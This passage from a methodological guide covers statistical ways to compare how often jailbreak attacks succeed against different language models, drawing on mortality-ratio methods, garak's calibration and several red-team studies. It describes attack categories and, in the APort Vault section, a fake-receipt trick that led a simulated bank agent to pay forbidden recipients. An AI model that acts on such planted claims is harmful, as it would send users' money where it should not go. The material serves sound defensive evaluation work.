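Direct standardization needs a usable success rate for every attack type on every model, which evaluators don't always have. A company may publish how many attacks of each type it ran but only the total number of successes, or a log may contain just five multi-turn attempts on a model. Indirect standardization still works in both cases because it uses type-specific rates from other models. The evaluator calculates how many of the attacks would have succeeded at those rates and compares this expected number with the observed number.

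Neison, the actuary who answered Chadwick, used this method in 1851 to study heavy drinkers. Keiding and Clayton report that he counted 357 deaths in about 6,100 years of observed life, compared with the 110 expected from the general population's death rates. Westergaard's comparison of doctors with other Danish men used the same kind of calculation. Neison's method requires the ages of the people under observation but not the ages at which they died. This was useful again in 1905, when statisticians studied the falling English birth rate. English records didn't give the mother's age, so they used Sweden's birth rates for each age group to calculate how many births to expect.

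### Working out the ratio

Let $n_k$ be the number of attempts of type $k$ on the model, $s_k$ the number that succeeded, and $r_k$ the reference rate for that type. The observed-to-expected ratio is

$$\frac{O}{E}=\frac{\sum_k s_k}{\sum_k n_k\,r_k}$$

The numerator is the total number of successful attacks on the model, so it doesn't require a breakdown by attack type. In mortality studies, the equivalent ratio of observed to expected deaths is called the standardized mortality ratio.

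Suppose a panel of other models failed on 2% of plain requests, 10% of role-play attempts and 30% of multi-turn attempts.

| | Reference rate | Attempts on A | Expected on A | Attempts on B | Expected on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 2% | 200 | 4 | 600 | 12 |
| Role-play | 10% | 300 | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 500 | 150 | 100 | 30 |
| Expected successes | | | 184 | | 72 |
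| Observed successes | | | 232 | | 107 |
| Observed/expected | | | 1.26 | | 1.49 |

Attacks on A succeeded 26% more often than the same attacks would have against the panel, and attacks on B succeeded 49% more often. In this example, the ratios rank the two models correctly, even though A's crude rate is more than double B's.

The approximate standard error of the ratio is $\sqrt{O}/E$, which gives 0.083 for A and 0.144 for B. The formula treats $E$ as exact and assumes that successes are rare and independent, so that the variance of their count is about equal to the count itself. When successes are common, this overstates the variance. A's 500 multi-turn attempts produced 200 successes, so the formula uses a variance of 200, but at a 40% success rate the variance is 500 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 120. Calculating the variance this way for each attack type reduces the standard errors to 0.066 and 0.120.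 The formula can also understate the error, because it leaves out uncertainty in the reference rates and the tendency of one person's attacks to succeed or fail together.

The observed-to-expected ratio stays stable when some attack types have few attempts. If B had received only five multi-turn attempts, one more success among them would raise its directly standardized rate by 6 percentage points, nearly a third of the 20.3%, but would raise the ratio by only about 0.02. The ratio is stable because those attempts contribute little to it. They would account for only 1.5 of 43.5 expected successes, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing from the ratio about how B handles multi-turn attacks.

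### A worse model with a better ratio

The method's main fault appears when we add a third model to the comparison. Model C (unrelated to the C in the earlier example about refused requests) received the same attack mix as B. Attackers succeeded on 9 of 600 plain requests, 33 of 300 role-play attempts and 42 of 100 multi-turn attempts. With this few attempts, chance alone could explain the small gaps between A and C, so we assume for this example that the observed rates are the true ones.

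| | Model A | Model C | A ÷ reference | C ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1% | 1.5% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Role-play | 10% | 11% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Multi-turn | 40% | 42% | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| Observed/expected | 232/184 | 84/72 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Directly standardized, 40/30/30 | 15.4% | 16.5% | | |

C is worse than A against every attack type, yet its overall ratio is better. Direct standardization ranks the two models correctly.

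The error comes from the weights. Write $e_k = n_k r_k$ for the expected successes of type $k$ and $p_k$ for the model's own rate. Then

$$\frac{O}{E}=\sum_k\frac{e_k}{E}\times\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

The overall ratio is an average of the type-specific ratios, each weighted by that type's share of the model's expected successes, which depends on the model's own attack mix. Both models do worst, relative to the panel, against multi-turn attacks, which account for 82% of A's expected successes but only 42% of C's. If C had received A's attack mix, its ratio would have been 1.34.

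Indirect standardization removes most of the distortion in this example. A's crude rate is 2.8 times C's (23.2% against 8.4%), but its observed-to-expected ratio is only 1.08 times C's. A crude comparison is equivalent to an indirect standardization that uses the same reference rate for every attack type. Realistic reference rates improve on this by accounting for how much stronger multi-turn attacks usually are, but they can't account for how a particular model departs from the usual pattern.

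The choice of panel can also decide the ranking. If the panel had failed on 40% of multi-turn attempts instead of 30%, A's ratio would be 0.99 and C's 1.02, which is the right order. The ranking reverses when the panel's multi-turn rate is about 37%. An evaluator who saw only the two ratios couldn't tell whether the panel's rate was above or below that.

Some publications multiply each ratio by the panel's overall rate and call the result an indirectly standardized rate. The panel's overall rate would be 12.8% under the 40/30/30 mix, so this gives 16.1% for A and 14.9% for C. These rates have the same fault as the ratios, even though they look like ordinary success rates.

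### Yule's criticism

In 1934, Udny Yule called indirect standardization "hardly a method of standardisation at all". Official reports standardized the death rates of many districts against one national standard, and readers compared the districts with one another. Yule argued that if each district's index is valid, dividing one by another should also give a valid comparison of the two districts. Indirect standardization fails this test.

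The comparison of models A and C fails the test in the same way. C's rates are 50%, 10% and 5% higher than A's for the three attack types, so any average of those differences would put C between 5% and 50% above A. But dividing C's ratio by A's gives 0.93, which puts C 7% below A.

The method is safe for comparing just two populations, as Yule acknowledged in a passage quoted in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021). An evaluator can therefore use one model as the reference for the other. At A's type-specific rates, the attacks on C would have produced 6 + 30 + 40 = 76 successes. C had 84, so its ratio to A is 1.11, which correctly ranks C as the worse model. The calculation requires a breakdown of successes by attack type for A but not for C, so it is useful when a company has full records for its own model but only the total number of successes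 for a competitor's.

Ratios are also comparable when the attack mixes are the same. B and C received identical mixes, so dividing 1.49 by 1.17 shows that B fails about 27% more often than C on that mix.

If the mixes differ, a constant ratio rescues the method. Suppose a model's rate is the same multiple $\theta$ of the reference rate for every attack type, so that $p_k=\theta r_k$. Then

$$\frac{O}{E}=\frac{\sum_k n_k\,\theta\,r_k}{\sum_k n_k\,r_k}=\theta$$

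The attempts cancel, and the model gets the same ratio under any attack mix. If every model meets this condition, each with its own $\theta$, the ratios rank them correctly and agree with direct standardization. Percy Stokes, discussing Yule's paper when it appeared, said that teachers already taught this condition, and it is also in the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. Yule warned that if the ratios vary greatly between ages, any single comparative figure "becomes of questionable value".

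### Checking for a constant ratio

Given results by attack type, the evaluator can divide the success rate for each type by its reference rate and see how much the ratios vary. Model A's ratios run from 0.50 to 1.33 and model C's from 0.75 to 1.40, so neither set is close to constant. Because these ranges overlap, unequal attack mixes can reverse the models' order, as they can with crude rates.

A significance test shows whether chance could explain the variation. It compares the successes $s_k$ of each type with the number predicted by a constant ratio $\hat\theta=O/E$:

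$$X^2=\sum_k\frac{(s_k-\hat\theta e_k)^2}{\hat\theta e_k}$$

With three attack types, a value above about 6 would be significant at the 5% level. A scores 4.1 and C scores 3.3, so both pass, even though the tested condition does not hold and its failure reversed their ranking. With ten times as many attempts and the same rates, they would score 41 and 33 and clearly fail. A pass in a small exercise is therefore weak evidence that the condition holds, and the evaluator should look at the size of the variation as well as its significance.

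An evaluator who has only the total number of successes can't run this check, yet the lack of a breakdown by type is one of the main reasons for using the method. James Kilpatrick recommended in 1962 that such a test come before any use of the ratio, and warned that without it the conclusions might apply to none of the people studied. One remedy is to ask the company to sort its successes by type, which for C means labelling 84 attacks.

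Without those labels, the total still limits the directly standardized rate to a range. Under the 40/30/30 mix, C's rate would be 5.6% if all 84 successes were plain requests and 25.2% if all were multi-turn attacks. That range includes A's 15.4%, so C's total and attack mix alone aren't enough to tell which model is safer.

### From ratios to regression

Kilpatrick also showed that the observed-to-expected ratio is the best estimate of $\theta$ if the ratio really is constant. Suppose the number of successes of each type follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events, with mean $\theta e_k$. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

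$$\sum_k\big(s_k\ln\theta-\theta e_k\big)$$

Its derivative is $O/\theta-E$, which is zero when $\theta=O/E$. No other index estimates $\theta$ more precisely under these assumptions.

The next step is to estimate the reference rates and the models' ratios together. If model $j$'s rate for attack type $k$ is $\theta_j\lambda_k$, then

$$\ln(\text{rate}_{jk})=\ln\theta_j+\ln\lambda_k$$

This is a regression with one term for the model and one for the attack type. Breslow and Day, and separately Osborn, fitted it in 1975 by repeating indirect standardization. They used provisional rates for each type to calculate each population's ratio, used those ratios to recalculate the rates, and repeated both steps until the values stopped changing. Modern software can fit the regression with one command.

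When fitted to A and C alone, the regression estimates C's rate at 1.08 times A's, which ranks the models correctly. With only two models, the estimate is always an average of the type-specific ratios between them (here 1.5, 1.1 and 1.05), so it can't rank a model as better if it is worse against every type. Adding B gives an estimate of 1.34 times A's rate for B and changes C's estimate to 1.05, because the ratios aren't quite constant across attack types and B's data affect the rate that the regression assigns to each type.

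Logistic regression is better when successes are common, because multiplying rates can produce predicted success rates above 100%. For an attack type that breaks the panel 70% of the time, B's ratio of 1.49 would give 104%. Logistic regression multiplies odds instead, so its predictions stay below 100%. The multilevel model described under direct standardization is a logistic regression with an extra term for any special weakness of one model to one attack type. If that term is large, the constant-ratio condition fails, and the evaluator should report an average of the model's estimated rates, weighted by a reference mix, instead of a single ratio.

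Regression requires success counts by attack type for each model it compares. If one model has only a total, the evaluator has to fit the regression to the other models and use their rates to calculate its expected number of successes, which again assumes a constant ratio.

### Evidence from hospital rankings

Comparing hospitals poses the same problem as comparing red-teamed models, since some hospitals admit much sicker patients than others. Several countries measure hospital quality by the ratio of observed to expected deaths, usually multiplied by 100, and the press and health authorities rank hospitals by it.

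An example from Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, shows how unfair this can be. Two hypothetical hospitals have the same death rates, 3% for urgent patients and 4% for other patients, while the national rates are 6% and 2%. If 20% of the first hospital's patients are urgent and 80% of the second's are, the first scores 136 and the second 61. A patient comparing these scores would wrongly conclude that the two equally good hospitals differ greatly in quality.

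In real data the distortion was usually much smaller. Pouw and colleagues examined 61 Dutch hospitals and found evidence that the effect of urgency differed between hospitals in 19 of 50 diagnosis groups, so the constant-ratio condition often failed. They then recalculated each hospital's score as if the hospital had the average share of urgent patients. The changes in score ranged from −2.6% to +5.5%, and no hospital moved between the categories "better than expected", "as expected" and "worse than expected".

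The result was worse for comorbidity, meaning the other illnesses a patient has. Giving every hospital the average pattern of comorbidity moved eight hospitals to a different category. One hospital's score rose from 95 to 123, and it fell from 23rd place to 57th. The effect of comorbidity differed between hospitals in only 7 of the 50 groups, but the hospitals' patients varied more in comorbidity than in urgency, which probably explains the larger changes.

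Red-team data may be closer to the second case. The share of urgent patients ranged from 38% to 76% across the Dutch hospitals, and the *RedTWIZ* planner's use of code translation varied about as widely across defending models. Pouw and colleagues suggest comparing hospitals only within groups that treat similar patients. An evaluator could likewise rank models only against others that faced similar attack mixes.

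Roessler and colleagues mathematically tested the ratio against five requirements they proposed for a fair measure. One is that a hospital with lower death rates in some groups of patients and higher rates in none should always rank better. When the reference rates come from outside the comparison, the ratio meets two of the five requirements. It always rises when a hospital's death rate rises in a group it treats, and it doesn't depend on the hospital's size. When the reference rates come from the hospitals being compared, the ratio meets none of the requirements.

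The second situation appeals to red teams because pooling the tested models gives reference rates without extra testing, but it compares a heavily tested model largely with itself. With pooled rates from A and B, their ratios are 0.93 and 1.19. If testers made ten times as many attempts on A, with the same mix and the same success rates, the ratios would become 0.99 and 1.36. A would look less safe and B much less safe, although neither model had changed. Taking the reference rates from a separate panel avoids this problem.

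*Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) offers a compromise for cases with too many types to standardize directly. It uses a regression to predict each patient's risk of death, sorts patients into about ten risk levels, and standardizes directly across those levels. In data on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, the results were very close to the observed-to-expected ratios. They differed more from the results of conventional direct standardization, where every hospital had some empty categories. Two of the eight worst hospitals under the conventional method weren't among the worst 40 under the new one.

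For jailbreaks, this would mean grouping attacks by difficulty. That could handle a long list of rare techniques, but it works poorly when the attacks that are hard to resist differ from model to model.

### garak's calibration scores

Garak, an open-source program that tests language models for security weaknesses, can score a model against others. It sends the model sets of attacks called probes, and programs called detectors flag the responses that count as failures. Its user guide, *going further*, warns that scores from different probes aren't on a common scale. A 90% pass rate may be poor on an easy probe and excellent on a hard one.

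The calibration described in garak's *Calibration* compares the model with a panel, which the developers call a "bag". They choose recent models of various sizes, take no more than two from any provider, and prefer models with open weights. For each combination of probe and detector, garak calculates

$$Z=\frac{\text{model's pass rate}-\text{panel's mean pass rate}}{\text{panel's standard deviation}}$$

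A positive score means a model did better than the panel's average. If the panel passed 70% of multi-turn attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, A's 60% would give it a score of −1 and C's 58% would give it −1.2. The developers set a minimum for the standard deviation because the formula would otherwise divide by zero whenever every panel member had the same pass rate.

Like the observed-to-expected ratio, this score uses other models' results to show what performance is normal on the same attacks. Both measures are relative, so they change when the panel changes. A model can also score well on a probe that succeeds against it most of the time, if the probe succeeds even more often against the panel. For this reason, the output described in garak's *Reporting* gives an absolute pass rate beside each relative score.

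However, garak makes the comparison separately for each probe and detector, so the model's attack mix can't affect an individual score. The ratio's fault arises because it adds up all the observed and expected successes before comparing them. garak also measures differences in standard deviations, so gaps of different sizes can produce scores of the same magnitude. If the panel passed 98% of plain requests with a standard deviation of one point, A's 99% would score +1 for a one-point difference, while its −1 on multi-turn attacks reflects a ten-point difference.

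garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes fixed rules for combining the scores. The program converts each pass rate and each relative score into a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and keeps the lower of the two. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades within each of two tiers of probes and gives the more important tier twice the weight. A harmonic mean emphasises low values, so grades of 5 and 1 average about 1.7 instead of 3. The method resembles direct standardization in that the same rules apply to every model in the same configuration. However, the result doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and garak's documentation warns against comparing it across versions or using it in place of the full report.

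The panel's average failure rates could serve as reference rates for indirect standardization. The attacks and detectors would have to match those in the evaluator's own log. If the panel had faced role-play attacks that were easier to resist, its failure rates would be lower and every other model would look bad by comparison.

### Choosing a method

*A Necessary and Sufficient Condition of Comparability for Using Standardized Mortality Ratio* describes the direct index of death rates as comparable across populations, though unstable in small ones. It describes the indirect ratio as more stable but not comparable in this way. For jailbreaks, the choice between the two methods depends mainly on which counts the evaluator has.

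- If every model has enough attempts and a known number of successes for each attack type, use direct standardization.
- If the successes are broken down by type but some types have few attempts, fit a regression or a multilevel model and average its estimated rates with the reference mix.
- If a model has only a total number of successes, calculate its observed-to-expected ratio and compare it with 1, the value for the panel. Rank such ratios against each other only if the models had nearly the same attack mix or there is good evidence that their ratios to the panel are roughly constant.
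- If only one of two models has a breakdown, use that model's rates as the reference for the other.

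## Running the same attacks on every model

Standardization corrects for differences in the attack mix after a test. An evaluator still planning a test can avoid most of that work by replaying one stored set of attacks on every model, or by randomly assigning attackers to models with a quota for each attack type.

### Two ways to equalize the attack mix

In a replay, every share gap in Kitagawa's formula is zero, so the crude rates are already standardized to the mix of the stored set. If Models A and B face the same 1,000 attacks in the 40/30/30 mix and fail at their usual rates, their crude rates are 15.4% and 20.3%.

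A replay also makes the comparison more precise, because the evaluator can compare the models attack by attack. Attacks that break both models or neither contribute nothing to the difference. If $b$ of the $n$ attacks break only the first model and $c$ break only the second, then

$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 120 of the 1,000 attacks break both models, 34 break only A and 83 break only B. The difference is −4.9 points with a standard error of 1.1 points. With a separate random sample of 1,000 attacks for each model, the standard error would be 1.7 points. (Both figures assume independent attacks.)

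Random assignment suits tests in which people write new attacks during the test. Every model then has the same chance of getting the best attackers, which balances skill on average even if nobody has recorded it. Quotas fix the share of each attack type exactly. Hiding the models' names, as Dziemian and colleagues did, isn't enough, because participants can still choose how much effort to put into each model.

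With few attackers, random assignment can still give one model a more skilled group. Suppose 20 people make 50 attempts each, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. If ten of them attack one model and ten the other, differences in skill alone give the comparison a standard error of about 9 points (20 × √(2/10)). If all 20 attack both models, with 25 attempts on each, differences in skill mostly cancel and the standard error is about 3 points. This assumes that skill helps about equally against both models. People also learn from the first model they attack, so the order of the models should be randomized for each person.

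*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a small test in which forty red teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings for how much it reasoned before answering. The red teamers didn't know which setting they faced, the order was random, and the organisers rotated people between batches. The organisers set a quota of 20 successes per setting and measured how many attempts each success took. This quota gives the estimate for every setting about the same relative precision (roughly 1/√20, or 22%), whereas a quota of attempts could leave very few successes against the strongest setting.

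*IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a larger test in which 127 people attacked three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version of it trained to resist conflicting instructions, and that trained version with a monitor (a second model that checks its responses). Each person received ten combinations of a system and a task type. Usually 17 people attacked each combination, and those who succeeded shared a $510 prize. Each earned more when fewer succeeded, which rewarded effort on hard targets and discouraged sharing attacks.

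| | Assignments | Average attempts | Assignments that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| Trained version | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| Trained version with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

It isn't clear whether the organisers drew the combinations at random. People also tried longer against the two harder systems, even though the assignments were equal. Here that strengthens the conclusion, because those systems broke less often despite receiving more attempts. Ten assignments each would make 1,270, but the table covers only 804. If people had given up more often on the harder systems, those systems' success rates would be too high. The nearly equal totals across systems make that unlikely, but an evaluator should still count every assignment, including abandoned ones.

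### Steps for an equal test

1. Choose the goals, the definition of success, the judge and the attack mix before anyone attacks.
2. For a replay, collect attacks from several sources and record which model each one first broke. For a live test, give every attacker the same instructions.
3. Set the number of attempts of each type per model. For the 40/30/30 mix, that could be 400 plain requests, 300 role-play attempts and 300 multi-turn attempts.
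4. In a live test, assign each attacker to every model in random order, and hide the models' names.
5. Set one limit on tries per goal, and decide in advance how to count errors and blocked requests.
6. Test all the models in the same period, and repeat failed runs until every model has a full set. (Maple and colleagues lost two of their ten models when a hosting company changed its service.)
7. Judge all the responses together, with the models' names hidden from the judge.

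Attackers may miss a quota, or a few runs may fail permanently. Direct standardization can then correct the small imbalance that remains, if the log is detailed enough.

### What to log for each attempt

| Record | What it should include | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | The method planned before the first message, the goal and the setting | Checking and correcting the attack mix |
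| Attacker | The person or automated search, and the instructions they received | Grouping attempts that tend to succeed together |
| Attempt number | The position among that attacker's tries at the goal, and the order of the models | Applying one budget and checking for learning |
| Judge | The method, underlying model, version, settings and verdict | Separating a change of judge from a change in safety |
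| Model version | The exact checkpoint, date, settings and any filters | Repeating the test on the same system |

The log should also keep the full conversation, so that someone can judge it again or replay it.

A model's public name doesn't reliably identify its version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was used to help write some of the MLCommons prompts, and the test included a compressed copy of it under the name Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. In the next version, Maple and colleagues will match models by checkpoint instead of by name.

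The judge needs an equally full description. *JailMeter* (2026) compares jailbreak-judging methods across four underlying models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.1. Most methods improved with a more capable model, but one lenient method, which counts any response related to the original request as a success, gave even more inflated results. The judging method needs to be recorded along with the model, because *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports that methods using the same model varied substantially in how well they agreed with people.

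### APort Vault

The APort Vault benchmark, a September 2026 replay of 4,371 attacks on 14 models from eight companies, shows what shared attacks can and can't fix. The attacks came from a public contest that Uchibeke ran with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to make an AI agent at a simulated bank send money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke founded a company that develops a check for blocking forbidden payments, and the benchmark also tests that check, so Uchibeke has a commercial interest in showing that models need one. The figures below come from runs without the check.

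The bank had five levels with different payment rules, and each attack belonged to only one level. Levels 2 to 4 allowed payments to some recipients but not others.

| | Runs | Runs with a payment request | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 25,901 | 773 | 3.0% |
| Level 3 | 15,969 | 13 | 0.1% |
| Level 4 | 34,972 | 27,757 | 79.4% |
| Levels 2 to 4 | 76,842 | 28,543 | 37.1% |

Level 4 supplied 97.2% of the requests. Uchibeke warns that a pooled figure like 37.1% "describes the tested mixture rather than the models". Giving each level equal weight would lower the figure to 27.5% without any change in the models.

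For a fairer comparison, Uchibeke used the 1,293 Level 4 prompts that every model had completed as single messages. The share of these prompts on which a model requested a payment ranged from 71.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 84.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unequal attack mixes can't explain this range, but the rates still don't rank the models by safety, because a payment request at Level 4 was often permitted and so was not a successful attack. The agent's instructions were to make properly documented payments to one approved recipient. On 809 of the prompts, all 14 models requested a payment, always to that recipient.

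Payments to forbidden recipients are a better measure of failure, and there were only 140 in the 76,842 runs. They came from 24 of the 790 attack sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. If session $i$ produced $x_i$ successes, together they are worth roughly

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

independent successes. The largest session alone adds 67² to the denominator, so the result is at most 140²/67², or about 4.4. The total therefore has a relative standard error of at least 48%, compared with 8% for 140 independent successes. Replaying an attack on more models adds runs, but it doesn't add attackers.

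Most of the forbidden payments came from one trick, a fake receipt showing that the bank had already verified the recipient. The attacker's message contained such a receipt in 103 attacks from eight sessions. These attacks caused 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 runs when Uchibeke replayed the whole conversation, but only one in 532 runs with just the final message. The trick worked on seven of the 14 models, so a ranking by forbidden payments would mostly show which models were vulnerable to fake receipts.

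The grid also has gaps, since Uchibeke completed only 225,964 of the 244,776 planned runs. With the payment check in place, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have no replays of whole conversations, and Qwen3.8 Max has only some. Averaging whatever each model completed would make the attack mixes unequal again, so the comparison above uses only prompts that all 14 models completed.

AI companies' own filters blocked 582 runs before the prompt reached the model, and 538 of those were for GPT-6 Astra. Uchibeke counted them as runs without a payment. That makes sense for a customer who will use the model with its filter, but it overstates how well the model itself resists attacks.

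### How stored attacks lose their value

Attacks become outdated as models and defences change. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes how computer security researchers used intrusion-detection data from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years. A low success rate on old attacks may only mean that developers have fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

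Models may also have seen the attacks in training. Uchibeke found that 36 prompts matched material that was public during the contest, and added a marker string to the released data so that people can recognise the data if a model later reproduces it. Removing known attacks from the training data may not be enough. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* hypothesises that training on a benchmark's format could raise scores even if the model never sees the test items.

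Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret. They tested only models with open weights, partly to control who kept the data. Secrecy makes independent checking harder, so they retain the full records for authorised auditors. The plain requests underlying the attack prompts still came from a public set, which they plan to replace with a private one.

A stored attack can fail when rerun on the same model it originally broke. This happened with many attacks in the Arena's replay, so an evaluator should run each attack several times.

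Replaying a conversation is harder still, because the attacker wrote the later messages in response to another model's answers. The evaluator can resend only the attacker's messages, as Uchibeke did, or also include the original model's answers. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) tested the second method with one multi-turn attack on four models. Conversations containing another model's answers worked about as well as those containing the target model's own.

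The source of the attacks can bias the ranking too. When the organisers of the 2025 agent competition replayed its attacks, the attacks worked best on the models they were written for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, also shared weaknesses. A set written mainly against one company's models therefore favours models from other companies.

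Researchers had already seen this bias in ordinary language tests. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model, then tested 18 models on the rest. Nearly all the models scored lower, especially those built on the same base as the filtering model. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With scores so close together, a few questions could change the order.

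Zhang and colleagues found much less bias in jailbreak prompts. They generated attacks on four small models, kept the 500 prompts that broke the most models, and tested them on other models. When they rebuilt the set without any Llama models, the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. When they built a second set without reusing any prompts, only 4 of 45 pairs of models changed order.

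The two results may differ because Phang and colleagues filtered with one model at a time, while Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that worked on several. An evaluator should probably also choose prompts that work on several models, using unrelated models that aren't in the comparison. But choosing only the most successful prompts makes models harder to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues could clearly separate 87% of model pairs with randomly chosen prompts, but only 71% with the most successful ones, because those broke nearly every model.

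### Fixed and adaptive tests

An adaptive test and a fixed set measure different things, as do the Arena and its replay. The fixed set measures how often known attacks work, while an adaptive test with equal effort measures how often attackers succeed within a given budget when they can respond to the model's defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers often succeeded where fixed sets had suggested near-zero success rates.

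The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model fails on 2% of stored attacks because its developer trained it on similar ones, and another fails on 10%. Attackers then write new variations, each of which has a 5% chance of breaking the first model and a 1% chance of breaking the second. In 50 independent tries, they have a 92% chance of breaking the first model at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) and a 39% chance of breaking the second. The first model is therefore safer against people who copy old attacks but less safe against people who keep trying new ones.

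The test of o1-preview measured both kinds of resistance. After people found 20 successful attacks at each reasoning setting, the organisers tested each setting against the 80 attacks found at the other four.

| Reasoning setting | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Stored attacks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

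Setting 2 was the second hardest to break with new attacks but the second easiest with stored ones. Chance could explain this, because each average has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 attempts, and the 9-point gap between settings 2 and 3 on stored attacks has a standard error of about 7 points. Setting 1 was the easiest to break in both tests.

In *IH-Challenge*, adding the monitor to the trained model gave little or no benefit on fixed sets of attacks. Against people who adapted their attacks, the success rate was 7.1% with the monitor and 11.7% without it. This difference, about 19 successes versus 31, could be due to chance, but an automated attacker that learned from its results also made slower progress against the monitored system. An evaluator who used only the fixed sets might have discarded a useful defence.

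In an adaptive test, the evaluator should match the attackers and their budget across models and let the attackers choose their techniques. Those choices will depend partly on the models' answers, so the evaluator should compare overall results without standardizing by technique, and report the techniques separately.

When attackers eventually break every model, the effort they needed is more informative than whether they succeeded. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every system broke. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes testing four models under identical conditions to estimate how much money a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker.

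Fixed attack sets take less work to repeat and are good for checking whether a new version of a model is more vulnerable to known attacks. Zhang and colleagues don't regard their set as a replacement for red teaming. A company worried about determined attackers also needs an adaptive test, and should report the two results separately because averaging them would require another arbitrary choice of weights.
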